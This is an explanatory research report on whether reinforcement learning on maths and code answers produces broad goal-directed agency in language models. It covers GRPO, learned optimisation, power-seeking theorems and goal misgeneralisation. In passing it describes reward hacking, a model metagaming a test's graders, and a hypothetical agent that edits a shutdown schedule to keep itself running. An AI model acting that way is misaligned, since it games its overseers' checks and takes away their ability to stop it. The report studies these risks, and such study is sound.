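# Does reinforcement learning on narrow scientific tasks produce broad goal-directed agency?

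## The training method and four things "agency" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's output fits some target. Since about 2024, developers have relied heavily on a stage of training that uses problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem in mathematics, programming or science, another program checks the final answer, and the weights change so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches little more than skill at the problems or also produces goal-directed agency, which means choosing actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adapting them when circumstances change. Such agency is "broad" if it holds across many settings, including ones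 unrelated to mathematics.

If rewarding correct proofs also teaches a system to pursue goals in general, a laboratory can't build a first-rate artificial mathematician without added risks, such as the system working around the people supervising it. The laboratory could avoid most of those risks if the training produces only skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unsafe or unethical means toward a longer-term goal. They add that more goal-directed models can probably serve as more autonomous agents, so a developer might well train for the trait.

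### From text prediction to rewarded answers

Few developers publish the full course of a training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in order.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developers trained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages, academic papers and code. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. The developers then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics and code, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. So even the "base" model, before any reinforcement learning, has been trained on a good deal of step-by-step problem solving.

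Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the same kind of prediction, with a much smaller dataset of about 2.3 million worked examples in this case. Other language models wrote most of the reasoning in these examples. In a shorter stage after that, the model learns to prefer the better of two responses across 200,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning comes last, with about 105,000 prompts. The model has no worked answer to copy, so it writes its own attempts, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores them. Training is "outcome-based" when the score depends only on the final result. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which the model gets a reward only if a check shows that its answer is correct. The checking program compares mathematical answers with a reference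 and runs tests on code. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided learned graders for reasoning problems because in large training runs they are prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways the designers did not intend.

In the simplest case, an attempt is a single response to a single prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training in which the model acts many times before the task ends, for instance by running a search, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Mathematically, the first is a one-step decision problem, while the second has many steps, with an environment that changes between them and that the model only partly observes.

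### Eight attempts at one problem

The most widely used way of turning scores into changes of weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The idea is to compare a model's attempts at a problem with one another. The trainer samples a group of attempts, scores each, and computes for each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

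If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ, is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one.

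The update then makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely in its context, with a weight of 1.73, and every token of the six wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.58. A limit on the size of each change keeps a single update from changing the model too much.

Every step in an attempt gets the same score. If one of the correct attempts contains a page of useless algebra, that page still gets +1.73. The good reasoning in a wrong attempt gets −0.58, even if the only mistake was an arithmetic slip in the last line. Useful steps score higher only on average, over many attempts, because they appear more often in the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative that scores each step separately, but this requires a grader able to judge steps.

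The size of the push depends on how the group as a whole did:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no update | – |

A lone success is reinforced strongly, and a problem that the model always or never solves produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two averages. The first is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make a correct attempt more likely, and the second is the same average for wrong attempts. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of groups of eight that produce no update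 at 44%. Variants of the method are common. The Olmo developers discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and they don't divide by the standard deviation because they say doing so gives too much weight to problems that are far too easy or too hard. In the example above, their advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25.

This arithmetic gives a correct attempt +1.73 whether it succeeded through a trick for integrals, a habit of checking each line, or a shrewd guess about what the checking program accepts. The trick would help only with integrals, while the other two could show up almost anywhere. Only experiments can establish which of them training strengthens in a real model.

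### Two senses of "narrow"

A chess program that starts from random weights and learns only by playing chess against itself is narrowly trained in the full sense. It has no concept of an exam, a company or an off switch, because its training included nothing but chess.

When a language model gets extra training on mathematics, only the last stage of its training is narrow. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, DeepSeek's researchers took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers and a required format, on problems in mathematics, code and logic. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses grew longer, and it went back over its own work more often, although it wasn't rewarded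 for this. It remained weak at writing and general questions, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the narrow focus of the training.

The habit of rechecking one's work shows why the two senses need separate treatment. A new habit in a chess program must have come from its chess training. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward may have created the habit, or it may have made more frequent a habit the model had already learned from human text, where people often stop and correct themselves. The same uncertainty applies to any sign of goal pursuit in a language model, since human text is also full of people with goals.

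It helps to compare several runs that start from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues released such a set, with separate reinforcement learning runs on mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. They also removed training problems that overlapped with the earlier training text, because of a known problem with contaminated tests. If a model has already seen the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its scores as much as real rewards do.

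Most models in everyday use are not narrow even in the second sense. In the reinforcement learning stage of the main Olmo 3 reasoning model, only about half of the prompts are mathematics or code. The rest train it to follow precise instructions and to hold a conversation, which another language model grades. The companies with the largest training runs do not publish their mix of training tasks, so outsiders cannot simply attribute a broad trait in one of their models to training on mathematics.

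### Four parts of agency

"Agency" is too vague to test. Researchers have instead tested four different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Planning skill is the ability to find a sequence of actions that leads to a result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language model in a small maze where it had to fetch a key to unlock a door blocking the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 trials. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of trials. Some of the key-fetching in the first maze may therefore not have been planning.

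Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. For example, a model given a suspiciously tidy set of files and a bug report from a company with an implausible name might write in its reasoning that this is probably a test. It is metagaming if it then reasons about how the test's graders work, beyond anything in the task as described.

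Agency can also mean pursuing a goal or score across settings. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through. A model could give up or start again. Rebuilding the tower shows persistence at one task. Broad pursuit would mean that the same model also persists at other tasks, such as debugging, bargaining and looking up train times. A model can also pursue the score itself. This is called reward-seeking, and it means that the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

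Finally, instrumental behaviour means seeking things such as resources, continued operation or freedom from oversight, which are useful for many different goals. For example, an agent in the middle of a long calculation might find that an administrator will switch off the machine at midnight, and edit the schedule to keep it running. Arghal and colleagues also call the key in their maze an instrumental goal. This is correct but can mislead, because the key only helps with one door, while the worry about AI systems concerns things that help with nearly any goal, such as staying switched on.

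The chess program plans very well but has no situational awareness. A chatbot can accurately describe itself as a language model because its training text described them, yet pursue no goal after the conversation ends. The agent that edits the schedule has to know what it is running on, work out how to change that, and have a goal that the shutdown would interfere with. Evidence that training improves planning is relevant to frightening cases like this one, but it falls far short of showing that they will occur.

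### What a model can do and what it tends to do

For each part of agency, we can also ask about both a system's ability and its propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensity as what a system tends to do. For example, a model has the ability to edit the shutdown schedule if it could do so when told to, and its propensity is how often it does so unasked.

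Everitt and colleagues built this distinction into a measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities toward a given goal, and compute it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) ÷ (result with full use of ability − result of random actions)

In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose that random choice gives an average tower of 15 cm, that a model using all its skill would reach 18 cm, and that it actually reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 3 cm over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. To estimate the 18 cm, the researchers tested separately how well the model judges the height of a single block, then simulated the tower it would build if it measured with the same care.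 Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Encouraging prompts helped somewhat. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, but the range of tasks was narrow, since all of them involved blocks. A more serious limit for this report is that the results, which date from spring 2025, show little about what outcome-based training does to goal-directedness. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

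Propensities affect even ordinary performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar abilities differ predictably in their results because their propensities differ. It studied preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about, but not power-seeking.

Confusing ability with propensity can make an experiment misleading in either direction. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, in which case the failure is not evidence about its goals. A model that never resists shutdown may just be bad at resisting. If successful resistance becomes more common during training, the model may have been inclined to resist all along and only become better at it. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system with bad aims could behave well in a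 test because doing so serves those aims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of measuring abilities and propensities "nascent" and warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice on AI safety already has providers examine their models' propensities as well as their abilities, and always assess the risk of losing control.

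Five kinds of evidence bear on whether narrow training produces broad agency, and each has its own gaps. The checkpoints in the table are copies of a model saved at successive points in training.

| Evidence | What it can show in principle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and small trained agents | Whether rewarding results can produce general goals at all, and under what conditions | Small agents have usually learned nothing from human text |
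| Controlled training experiments | What a given kind of training causes, by comparison with the same model without it | The runs are small beside those of the leading companies |
| Measurements at successive checkpoints | When a behaviour appears or grows | Several things change at once during a run, so timing alone does not identify a cause |
| Incidents and ordinary use | What real systems do, and sometimes how often | Outsiders rarely know how the developer trained the system |
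| The record of scientific discoveries | Which kinds of system produce new science | A discovery by a broad agent does not prove that the work needed one |

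## Why rewarding results might create general goals: theory and small trained agents

The argument that narrow training could produce broad goals has two steps. First, training has to produce a system that pursues some goal rather than one that repeats moves that worked before. Second, that goal has to give the system a reason to act outside its training tasks, for instance by gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. Most of the theory predates training language models on checkable answers, and much of it concerns abstract agents or small programs that have learned nothing from human text.

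### How training could build a system with a goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when a trained network will itself be an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Similarly, many neural networks may just apply fixed rules of thumb that training has tuned to do well at something. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call "mesa-optimisation", or learned optimisation. No programmer would have written down that network's objective. Their analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced brains that make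 plans, including plans not to have children.

Whether training finds such a network depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but chess has far too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues capture the difference in a small model. Training has a total amount of selecting to do, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. It can spend f(x) of this on building an internal search, which then contributes x bits of its own on every task. The rest goes into tuning rules for N kinds of task that have nothing in common. Each kind of task therefore gets

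(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search takes 10 bits to build. With 5 kinds of task, a network without search gets 1,000/5 = 200 bits on each, and a 10-bit search lowers this to 900/5 + 10 = 190. With 100 kinds of task, the same search raises the figure from 10 to 19, so search helps when the tasks are varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but they use it to suggest that developers could make learned optimisation less likely by keeping each system's training tasks highly restricted.

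Training on mathematics covers one subject, but nearly every problem is new, so a model can't solve competition problems by recalling stored answers. Under the small model, we should therefore expect some pressure towards internal search even here. Hubinger and colleagues list two further conditions that favour search, both of which language models meet. One is memory for intermediate results, which a reasoning model has in the text it writes before answering. The other is a need to predict humans, because a system that can model people's choices may be able to reuse the same machinery to make its own. However, a search for a proof only has to rank steps in a proof, and nothing in the small model implies that the search's objective will concern anything else.

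Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that to solve a hard problem, a system has to keep pursuing the outcome, notice when an approach has failed and find a way around the obstacle. In their view, wanting an outcome amounts to this in practice, and rewarding success at hard tasks strengthens it whatever the tasks are about. The way outcome-based training works gives them some support, since an update strengthens everything that came before a success, including general persistence. But this doesn't settle how broadly the persistence generalizes, because a model could work persistently on a proof and have no tendency to do anything once the proof is finished.

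*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned a model that predicts what its actions do if it can achieve a wide range of goals, each taking many steps, nearly as well as possible. It also proves that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch some unknown share of the time. The observer asks a robot to choose between two goals, having the hatch open more than k times in 100 pulls or having it open at most k times. A competent robot picks the first goal when k is small and the second when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, the observer can infer that the robot estimates the lever works about 70% of the time. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

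The theorem rules out a general agent made only of rules of thumb that involve no prediction. It is less useful for understanding narrow training, because it assumes an agent that already achieves many goals. The converse is false, since a weather model predicts the atmosphere very well but pursues no goals.

### Why different goals might call for the same means

The second step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend towards the same instrumental behaviour. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Besides resources and continued operation, the traditional list of things such agents would seek includes keeping their present goals, gaining information and improving their reasoning. If the idea is right, we can predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing its goals.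 The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave an old example in which a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might convert the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. In the smallest case that shows how the theorem works, an agent can either shut down permanently or continue to its choice of three other states, A, B or C. It stays forever in whichever of the four states it reaches, so only that state's reward matters.

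If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from one distribution, for example as random numbers between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown three times in four. If the second option led to 99 end states instead of three, the best policy would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most reshufflings of a given set of rewards. They prove that the pattern holds in any environment with finitely many states where one option leads to a set of final outcomes that contains a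 copy of what the other option offers. In Pac-Man, a player who dies right away can reach only the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of rewarding those outcomes make it best to stay alive, even though most of those ways look nothing like the game's real scoring.

They also define power as the average, over possible rewards, of the best result an agent can get from its current position. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The position with three open end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. By this definition, avoiding shutdown counts as seeking power.

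But trained networks are not optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards. The reward in mathematical training is also very unlike a random draw. It is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so whether the model keeps running after it has answered doesn't affect the score. Being switched off halfway through a problem would lower the score, but a model that only writes answers has no way to prevent that. Longer tasks in which a model operates a computer could give it a way.

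### What a count of possible rewards can predict

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the step from "most possible rewards" to "most trained systems". Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, and that reshuffling those values on paper doesn't show which other values it might easily have had. For example, someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her has a reshuffled counterpart with the opposite preference. It doesn't follow that the helpful person could easily have become a robber, because upbringing and learning produced their values. Training also produces some values much more readily than others, and the theorem has no term for this.

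Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to reverse by replacing the shutdown state with a large set of connected, harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the case with three other end states, ten kinds of sheep-counting would make 13 end states, and the best policy would lead the agent to count sheep 10 times in 13. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that all ten sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. But they would then have to give up the method of counting states, on which the prediction about shutdown also depended.

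This objection is a strong one against reading the theorem as a forecast, but it weakens the informal idea behind the theorem less. An agent with one goal, such as finishing a long calculation, will usually do better at it if nobody switches it off, however we count the states. Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but asks for an argument that agents will pursue it even when doing so would greatly harm others. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

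*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how far the case for power-seeking holds when we assume almost nothing about an agent's goals. In its framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it makes available everything the other does and more. Staying alive roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually produce the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing.

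But most real choices involve giving something up, and the prediction often fails for those choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can guarantee that a random agent always tends towards the higher-ranked one. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves equal chances of the other three. A second option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows how likely each of two agents is to get an outcome it likes.

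| Option | Agent that likes every outcome but one | Agent that likes only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The agent with only one bad outcome chooses protection from it, while the agent with only one good outcome chooses help reaching it. Ranking the two options by how much power they give can't predict both choices. To predict which option an agent will take, we need to know something about its goals, and therefore about its training.

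Tarsney makes an exception for the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent of the kind he considers would want that ability, and many would run large risks to get it. So instrumental convergence predicts more about systems that have a real chance of overwhelming control than about systems that work among many other powerful parties.

Philosophers have also disputed individual items on the traditional list of convergent goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires have some predictable biases, including towards leaving less to chance and keeping their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues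 that a rational agent need not protect the goals it has. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the question of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and Bostrom's argument depends on the answer.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022, Turner challenged a different assumption, that an agent trained with a reward will pursue the reward. Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's routines for spotting and carrying rubbish get stronger. This doesn't require the robot to aim for button presses. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it, so a robot that aims for tidy floors does just as well in training as one that aims for button presses. Similarly, a model trained on mathematics might come to aim for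 correct answers, tidy reasoning or passing the checking program's tests, or it might form no lasting goal.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites a counterargument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The argument is most convincing for programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching ahead for positions with a high expected score. GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at one problem, has no such built-in search and belongs to the family of algorithms Turner had in mind.

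Turner later withdrew one part of the argument, the claim that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so training can't strengthen thoughts about reward until other motives are in place. A language model, however, has read about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what will score well, and those attempts succeed, training makes such reasoning more common. Turner now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it from ordinary training. Turner also distinguishes it from ordinary reward hacking, such as writing the expected test results into a program, which a model may do without caring about the reward signal itself.

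The argument does not resolve the broader worry. A robot that pursues tidy floors also has a goal, which its trainers may not have intended. Experiments are needed to determine which goal a system acquires and how it acts on that goal in a new setting.

### What small agents go on to pursue

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and training can't distinguish the two. Its behaviour in a maze with a blue door and a red object would show which it had learned. If it walks skilfully to the red object, its abilities have carried over to the new setting but the intended goal hasn't, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

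Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged obstacles well but tended to run past the coin to the right-hand end. In another of the group's experiments, which Thorstad recounts, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, without any general interest in resources.

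*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines more systematically what happens when an agent goes through two stages of training with different goals. Brown and Young trained small networks to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage in which the goal was a red or black object. Each stage lasted 3 million moves. Brown and Young then tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

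The agents were largely consistent in choosing between two unfamiliar objects, though nothing in their training required this. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and tested the scores on pairs they hadn't used to calculate them. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents also still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them.

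Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and training raises the total for the goal object until it reaches a fixed level. If that level is 6 and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives red and the cross shape a value of 3 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies 3 of the 6, so training splits the missing 3 equally between red and diamond, raising red to 4.5 and diamond to only 1.5. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a blue diamond, even though it was last trained to find diamonds. The full model has 57 adjustable numbers shared by 298 agents (the first 108 and others trained with distracting objects). When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

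A version of the model that ignores the order of the stages does nearly as well, so the evidence that the stages have lasting effects is stronger than the evidence that their order matters. The study also used only one kind of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent once. It is still relevant to language models, because their reinforcement learning on mathematics comes after a far larger stage of learning from text. If values persist in language models as they did in the mazes, the mathematical stage will modify existing tendencies rather than replace them.

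Thorstad doubts that such failures carry over to language models, since a system trained on text about nearly everything is much less likely to confuse keys with chests. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Broad training probably does rule out the crudest confusions. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question, while evidence of what it understands, is only weak evidence of what it tends to do when it is trying to finish a task and raise its score.

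### Looking for plans inside a network

All these experiments infer goals from behaviour. Researchers can make the inference precise by comparing an agent's actions with the best possible ones, by testing how well a hypothetical goal predicts the actions, or by working out what reward would make the actions sensible, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent with false beliefs about its surroundings can pursue a goal faithfully and still act badly, so any of these methods may fail to distinguish a weak goal from a mistaken belief. This is a reason to look at the network's internal activity as well.

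Two studies found planning inside game-playing neural networks. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally combines this network with a conventional search through possible moves, but they studied the network alone, as it picked a move in a single pass. Its internal activity contained information about moves it would need to make later in the same line of play. Disturbing the activity tied to those later moves was especially damaging to its choice of the current move. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planner, but the researchers could read from its activity the routes it was going to take, and editing that activity changed its route to match.

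These findings support the first step of the theoretical argument. Rewarding results at a puzzle can produce a network that represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. But the Sokoban agent was trained only on the puzzle, so its planning is limited to boxes and squares, and better planning only makes it better at Sokoban.

Arghal and colleagues took the same approach to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and had it navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Using activity from before the model reasoned about its move, the probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but recovered the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid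 would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often acted sensibly on an inaccurate internal map. But some of these matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves. Over all moves, the model's choices also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstruction.

The researchers used a second probe to predict the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the next five moves correctly in only about 7% of cases at best, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contained fairly clear information about the next move and weak signs of a longer plan. The evidence that the model used this information is weaker than Bush and colleagues' evidence for the Sokoban agent, because altering the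 activity at single layers did not change the model's moves.

GPT-OSS-20B had also been trained on a great deal of text before it was given a grid, so the study can't show which stage of training produced the plans. This difference from the Sokoban agent matters for any forecast about mathematical training. The Sokoban agent's planning is confined to the puzzle because the agent has no model of the world beyond it. A language model that gets the same kind of reward already has information about computers, companies and its own likely situation. If rewarded practice makes it a better planner, lack of knowledge will not confine its planning to mathematics. Whether the planning stays there depends on how the training changes the model's tendencies.

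## Training on maths and code answers: which other skills improve

Does a language model trained only on mathematics also get better at chemistry, medicine or planning? If it improved at nothing else, the training could hardly produce the general planning skill that broad agency requires. We therefore consider what rewarded practice makes a model able to do before considering what it makes the model tend to do.

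### One model trained three ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy had 140 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compared 16 attempts at each problem. The other two had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. The larger model reasoned at length before answering in one copy's set of solutions, but not in the other's.

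The table gives scores in percent on all 12 tests. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, ACPBench has questions about actions and plans, and HeadQA has exam questions for health professionals. The last four tests in the table cover conversation about a passage, common sense about time, following precise instructions, and recognising made-up information.

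| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
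| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test, though only slightly on some. The two SFT copies did as well or better on planning, but got worse at programming and at everything in the last four rows.

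Some of the apparent damage may be to the form of the model's answers rather than to its knowledge. In HaluEval, the model has to tell factual content from made-up content. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find a valid answer. When Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email, the SFT copy's response was full of words like "wait" and "alternatively", which it habitually uses when reasoning through maths problems. Either way, the SFT copies became less useful for ordinary requests.

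### Working out the transferability index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. It starts from the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

index = average relative gain on a group of tests ÷ average relative gain on the maths tests × 100%

For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, the relative gain on AIME 2024 is (55.7 − 13.0)/13.0 = 3.28. The gains on the other three maths tests are 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the average across all four is 1.76. In the second group of tests, the gains are 0.35 on GPQA, 0.37 on LiveCodeBench, 5.11 on ACPBench and 0.07 on HeadQA, with an average of 1.48. The index is 1.48/1.76, or 84%. The paper reports 79.6%, but the difference is too small to matter.

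Most of the group's 84% index comes from ACPBench, which had such a low starting score that its relative gain is about 14 times the next largest in the group. Without ACPBench, the average relative gain of the other three tests is 0.26 and the index falls to 15%. The index for the everyday tests also depends mostly on one test with a low starting score. It falls from 29% to about 5% without CoQA, which started at 10.0.

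The problem is clearer in the SFT copies. The copy trained on long reasoning has an index of 86% with ACPBench and about zero without it. The paper prints the index as 68.6%, which may be a transcription error because this copy's ACPBench score is also 68.6%. The copy trained on short solutions has an index of 741.5%, by far the highest of the three, because it improved so little at mathematics that the index divides by a very small number.

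The plain scores are a better guide. Reinforcement learning on mathematics added 15 percentage points in graduate-level science, 11 in programming and fewer than 3 on the health exams. The paper lists an average of 60.0 for the copy trained this way on the second group of tests, but its four scores average 51.0. The SFT copy trained on long reasoning averages 45.3, so the reinforcement learning copy still scores higher, but by 5.7 points rather than 14.7.

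### Planning skill or answer format

There are good reasons to doubt that maths practice taught the model to plan, even though its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. If it had, this would be the most relevant result here. Random guessing on an ordinary test with four options per question gives 25%, so a model at 10.7% is probably failing to give its answers in a form the scoring program accepts. A model that knows the answers to 65% of the questions, but gives them in that form only one time in six, would score about 11%.

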